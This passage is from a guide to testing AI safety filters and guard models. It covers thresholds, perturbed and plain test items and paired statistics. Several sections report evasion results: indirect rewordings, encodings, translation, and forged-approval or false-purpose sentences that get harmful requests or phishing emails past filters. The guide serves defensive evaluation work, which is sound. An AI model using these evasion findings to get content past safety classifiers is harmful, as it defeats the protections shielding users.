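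Karne's thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from another chatbot collection. When Karne reset them to flag 1% of those prompts, WildGuard's misses on 344 harmful requests rose from 177 to 258 and GPT-OSS Safeguard's rose from 162 to 270, so WildGuard went from missing more requests than GPT-OSS Safeguard to missing fewer. A company should therefore use its own traffic to set the thresholds if it can.

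When a service returns only a verdict, testers can't adjust its threshold, so they have to adjust the guard model's instead. They count how many safe texts the service flags, then set the guard model's threshold so that it flags the same number. *NormDetect* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, includes a similar comparison with a rival detector that had flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents. With its threshold set to flag 21 as well, NormDetect caught 61.2% of machine-written texts and the rival caught 60.3%, a difference too small to show which is better. That threshold was chosen using the evaluation data, which is acceptable for a quick check but not for a final result.

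Some services return a few severity levels. Azure has two severity scales and uses the coarser one by default, according to Microsoft's *Text Operations*, so testers should request the finer one and report the FNR and FPR at every level. They shouldn't estimate results between levels, because customers can't choose a setting there. If one filter has the lower FNR at every FPR that both can reach, it is better on that data. If each has the lower FNR at some FPRs, the choice depends on how many false alarms the company can accept.

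Bedrock's new scoring interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, leaves the threshold to the customer, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. It launched in June 2026 in seven regions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). Testers should check how many different scores it returns, since a numeric score can still be coarse.

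Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, found this problem when they asked general-purpose models to score emails for phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different scores. A threshold chosen to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4.0% of new ones. They then tried a stricter rule based on a separate set of n legitimate emails:

p = (1 + number of those emails that score at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

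The filter flags an email if p is 0.01 or less. This keeps the expected FPR at or below 1%, provided the new legitimate emails come from the same kind of source. Claude's FPR fell to 0.8%, and its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o used ten scores, and none of the usable ones could bring its FPR closer to the 1% target. Its FPR ended up at 0.1%, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. When a filter has this limitation, it is better to compare all the filters at an FPR it can reach than to insist on 1%.

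Guard models can be just as hard to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a model that reasons before it answers and whose scores are almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Testers should not change the thresholds once they have chosen them. *CrisisFake* (2026), another study of machine-written text, sets its thresholds using only a calibration set and keeps them the same for the test data.

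### 3. Test each item in plain and perturbed form

To measure robustness loss, testers need to run the plain version of each request as well as the adversarial one. Karne tested 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from blunt to indirect, without changing what each request asked for, and kept the thresholds at the WildChat level throughout.

| Guard model | Flagged, blunt wording | Flagged, indirect wording | Robustness loss |
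|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% | 15% | 79 points |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 40% | 59 points |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 45 points |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 120B | 76% | 59% | 17 points |

GPT-OSS Safeguard was the best of the four on indirect requests and the worst on blunt ones, so a test that used only one type of wording would have missed one of these results.

Testers also have to check that the altered text still makes the same request, because a filter is right to pass text that is no longer harmful. Two language models checked every rewrite in Karne's dataset, and 242 of the 647 requests needed more than one attempt. Two people then reviewed 100 of the sets of rewrites. One judged the request unchanged in 97% of them, and the other in 100%.

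Skipping this check nearly produced a false finding in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight safety filters. The model used to translate the harmful requests into Chinese silently refused 43% of them. In the first run, translation seemed to get 8% of requests past one filter and 23% to 38% past its rivals. The gap disappeared once all the translations were complete.

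### 4. Perturb the safe items too

Testers should make exactly the same changes to safe items as to unsafe ones, and choose safe items on similar subjects. In the Joint Research Centre's test, Granite Guardian tended to flag odd spelling, which would have looked like robustness if the test hadn't included altered safe items.

Leaving harmless indirect prompts out of a test can change which filter looks better. Karne tried to fix Qwen3Guard by training it on all three wordings of other harmful requests. Its recall on indirect requests that a chatbot would answer rose from 24% to 98%, but the share of harmless indirect prompts it flagged rose from 0.6% to 16.1%. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced that share to 1.1% and lowered recall to 89%. Without harmless indirect prompts in the test, the first version would have looked better because of its higher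 recall.

### 5. Add items written after the filters' release

New prompts can't be in a filter's training data if their writers haven't published them. To avoid the ambiguity in Young's results, the writers should match each new prompt to a public one in subject, bluntness and type of perturbation. If a filter then does much worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, it has probably learned the public ones.

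Cloud filters can change without a new release, so test items count as new only if they were written shortly before the test. Testing a hosted service also means sending it every item, so a private test set may not stay private unless the contract bars the provider from keeping the text. Writing a fresh set for the next round is safer.

### 6. Call the filter alone

Testing a filter together with a chatbot can count the chatbot's refusals as blocks by the filter, as may have happened in Wavestone's test. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how large this error can be in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They put WildGuard in front of two open models that accept text and images, and sent 100 harmful prompts through each of four combinations of model and encoding.

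When WildGuard blocked a prompt, the software returned a fixed message without calling the model. The researchers could therefore search for that exact message to distinguish blocks from the model's own refusals, and no prompt could count as both.

| What WildGuard received | Its blocks | Model's refusals | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
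| The encoded request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoding | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The same filter was tested in every row. In the first row, it couldn't detect anything because it reads only text. In the last, the testers gave it a plain request that no deployed filter would have received, and attack success fell to 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when it got the encoded text. Testers should therefore send a filter exactly the text it would get in use.

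The share of refusals that come from a filter doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevents, because the model might have refused the blocked prompts itself. Measuring the harm prevented requires a run without the filter. Zhang and colleagues found that WildGuard reduced attack success by 9 to 20 points when it read the encoded text, but appeared to reduce it by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request. They didn't test any cloud-platform filters, and a language model judged which answers were harmful, so the exact figures may not apply to other products.

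Cloud services usually let testers query the filter directly. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes a call that checks text without running a language model. Testers who can reach only the whole pipeline can count how often it returns the filter's fixed message, and also run the same prompts with the filter off.

Testing the filter alone gives equal weight to every miss, but a miss does little harm if the chatbot refuses the request anyway. Karne found that filters and chatbots tend to fail on the same requests. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that Google's Gemma 4 31B refused, but 4% of those that Gemma answered. A buyer who has already chosen a chatbot should therefore also report how many of each filter's misses the chatbot answers.

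### 7. Record the details and repeat the calls

A test can't be repeated if its report names only "Bedrock" or "Azure". Testers should record the product, endpoint, tier, model or API version, region, every setting and the dates of the first and last calls. Region matters because capabilities can vary between regions, according to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*. Each request to the ApplyGuardrail endpoint specifies either a numbered version of the customer's guardrail or the working draft, according to AWS. The number identifies the customer's saved settings, so it may stay the same when AWS updates the underlying model. Running a small fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the test can reveal an update in between.

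Some filters give different verdicts on the same text. Li, Huang and colleagues resent unaltered moderation requests to each system and found that general-purpose models changed their verdict 4.8% to 8.6% of the time. In Karne's study, GPT-OSS Safeguard changed its verdict between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs. An attack that changes 5% of a filter's verdicts may have had no effect if resending the same text changes 8%.

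A test that runs each of 100 prompts three times still has only 100 test items. Counting each run as a separate item would make the results look more certain than they are.

### Intervals and paired tests

Suppose a filter misses 30 of 100 unsafe prompts. Another 100 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% interval gives a range of true miss rates that fit the result, and the Wilson interval is a good choice for percentages from small samples:

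(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. For 30 misses in 100, the interval runs from about 22% to 40%. If another filter misses 22 of the same 100 prompts, its interval is about 15% to 31%.

The intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the filters differ, because both were tested on the same prompts. McNemar's test uses only the prompts that one filter caught and the other missed, since the rest don't help to choose between them. If the filters were equally good, each would be equally likely to miss such a prompt. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

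| | Missed by both | Missed only by A | Missed only by B | Total misses, A and B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that mostly agree | 20 | 10 | 2 | 30 and 22 | 0.04 |
| Filters that often disagree | 4 | 26 | 18 | 30 and 22 | 0.29 |

The totals are identical in both rows, but only the 10-to-2 split is good evidence of a difference. Zhang and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare results on the same prompts. Readers can't run this test when a benchmark publishes only totals, so testers should release the verdict on every item.

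Testers should also name their main comparison in advance. Someone who compares two equally good filters on 20 types of attack can expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance.

### A worked example

For example, a company could compare a cloud filter with a guard model on 200 unsafe and 200 safe prompts, all covered by both filters' policies. It would first use separate safe prompts to set each filter's threshold for a false positive rate of about 2%, then run every test prompt in plain and perturbed form.

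| | Cloud filter | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, plain: missed | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) |
| Unsafe, perturbed: missed | 90 (45%) | 64 (32%) |
| Safe, plain: flagged | 4 (2%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Safe, perturbed: flagged | 10 (5%) | 36 (18%) |

The cloud filter missed 34 plain unsafe prompts that the guard model caught, and the guard model missed 14 that the cloud filter caught (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.006). The two flagged almost the same number of plain safe prompts, so the guard model is better on plain text.

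The guard model clearly missed fewer perturbed unsafe prompts than the cloud filter. Forty prompts got past only the cloud filter, and 14 got past only the guard model (p ≈ 0.0005). The Wilson intervals for the miss rates still overlap slightly, at 38% to 52% for the cloud filter and 26% to 39% for the guard model.

Under the perturbation, the cloud filter's robustness loss is 15 points and the guard model's is 12. To compare these losses, the company checks whether the perturbation made one filter's verdict worse relative to the other's on each prompt. This happened to the cloud filter on 36 prompts and to the guard model on 30. The 3-point difference between the losses has a 95% interval of about −5 to 11, so either filter could be the more fragile one.

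After perturbation, the guard model flagged 13 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than the cloud filter did, but also 13 points more of the safe ones. Its lower miss rate may therefore come from flagging unusual text, whether or not it is unsafe. The company can check this by raising the guard model's threshold until it flags 5% of a separate set of perturbed safe prompts, then recounting the unsafe prompts it misses.

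The company can conclude that the guard model is better on ordinary text. It has no good evidence yet that the guard model is better on perturbed text, or that the cloud filter loses more when an attacker alters a prompt. If it had tested only perturbed unsafe prompts, it would have concluded that the guard model was better, with a p-value of 0.0005.

### Same payload, different filters

*Same Attack, Different Judge* is a useful model for this kind of test. Li, Huang and colleagues, at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory in China, sent the same attack text to hosted systems and to guard models running on their own machines. They used the same cut-offs for every system to turn its answer into an action, such as passing or blocking the text. They covered 50 attack variants and four tasks, with 100 cases per condition in most tests, and made 64,478 calls in total.

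The hosted systems were five general-purpose models from the GPT and GLM families, plus JEV, a TypeSafe AI product that returns probabilities for questions the developer writes in advance. Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 ran locally. The researchers left both out of the main moderation test because neither could answer its set of questions.

On moderation, JEV caught 79% of unaltered harmful requests and the general-purpose models caught 79% to 89%. Of the requests each model had caught, the strongest attack got 9% past JEV, 56% past GPT-6 Astra, 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol and between 15% and 28% past the GLM models. But this attack also narrowed what the user was asking for. Li, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that letting the new message through isn't necessarily a mistake, so some of the attack's counted successes may be correct verdicts.

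On phishing emails, the order changed:

| System | Phishing caught before attack | Share of those missed, forged-approval attack | Share of those missed, false-purpose attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 62% | 29% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 61–64% | 28–33% | 0–28% |
| GLM models | 77–81% | 8–11% | 0–28% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52% | not in the summary results | 62% |

The range of 0% to 28% covers all five general-purpose models together. Llama Guard 3 had the largest loss in the study. It had flagged 52 of the 100 phishing emails, but adding one sentence that misstated an email's purpose made it miss about 32 (62%) of those. Unless it also caught some emails it had missed before, its FNR rose from 48% to about 80%. Because the 62% is based on only 52 emails, its 95% interval is roughly 48% to 74%. Llama Guard 3 gave the same verdict every time on repeated unaltered emails, so random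 variation in its verdicts can't explain the loss. The same sentence made the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flag more hidden instructions, which suggests the effect depends on what a guard model has learned to detect.

The researchers didn't test Azure AI Content Safety, Bedrock Guardrails or Model Armor, so the results don't settle how well cloud filters resist attacks. They also didn't match false-positive rates across the systems they compared. In the moderation test, JEV flagged 27% of harmless requests, while the general-purpose models flagged 9% to 17%, so JEV may have resisted attacks partly by flagging more requests overall. The phishing result comes from one collection of English emails, and detecting phishing is a different task from labelling chatbot prompts.

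They treat a gap between two systems as real only when the systems' intervals don't overlap. Because every system judged the same cases, a paired test could have detected smaller differences.

### When the customer can't see inside the filter

All seven steps need labelled test data, but a filter may behave differently on real traffic. Privacy rules can stop a company from reading that traffic, and a cloud filter may return only a verdict. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) propose training or prompting another model to estimate whether each verdict is right. All three work at Microsoft, which sells Azure AI Content Safety.

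This "correctness model" is trained on public texts with known labels and the filter's verdicts on them. It then predicts whether the filter's verdict on a new text is correct. It needs no access to the filter's weights or scores, and no person has to read the new text. To imitate a change in traffic, Faulkner and colleagues tested the correctness model on each of 13 datasets in turn, leaving that dataset out of its training.

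| Filter | Filter's own accuracy | Best accuracy at judging its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples produced the best results. On Qwen3Guard's verdicts, though, the best version improved on trusting the filter for only six of the 13 datasets.

Anyone who knows a filter's yes-or-no verdict and whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. A correctness model that is right 84% of the time could therefore serve as a filter that is 84% accurate. Much of the gain in these figures may just mean that GPT-5.4 judges the text better than a small guard model. If so, the company could use GPT-5.4 as the filter, provided the cost and delay were acceptable.

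CorrectGuard seems most useful for deciding which verdicts need a second check. If a company accepts a 10% error rate, the best versions that give scores let it keep 24% to 36% of a filter's verdicts and send the rest to a stronger filter. Where the rules allow people to read some of the traffic, the company could also have them label more of the doubtful verdicts, but it would then have to weight the results to reflect normal traffic before calculating error rates.

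Correctness models, which predict whether a filter's verdict is right, are a poor way to compare two filters. Even the best-calibrated one had an average gap of about 20 points between its confidence and its actual accuracy on new datasets, which is larger than many of the differences a buyer wants to measure. Faulkner and colleagues also used only open guard models as stand-ins for closed filters, so it is unknown how well the method predicts errors by Azure or Bedrock. A stricter privacy option, which replaces each text with a noisy string of bits, changed accuracy by between −0.5 and 3.1 points.
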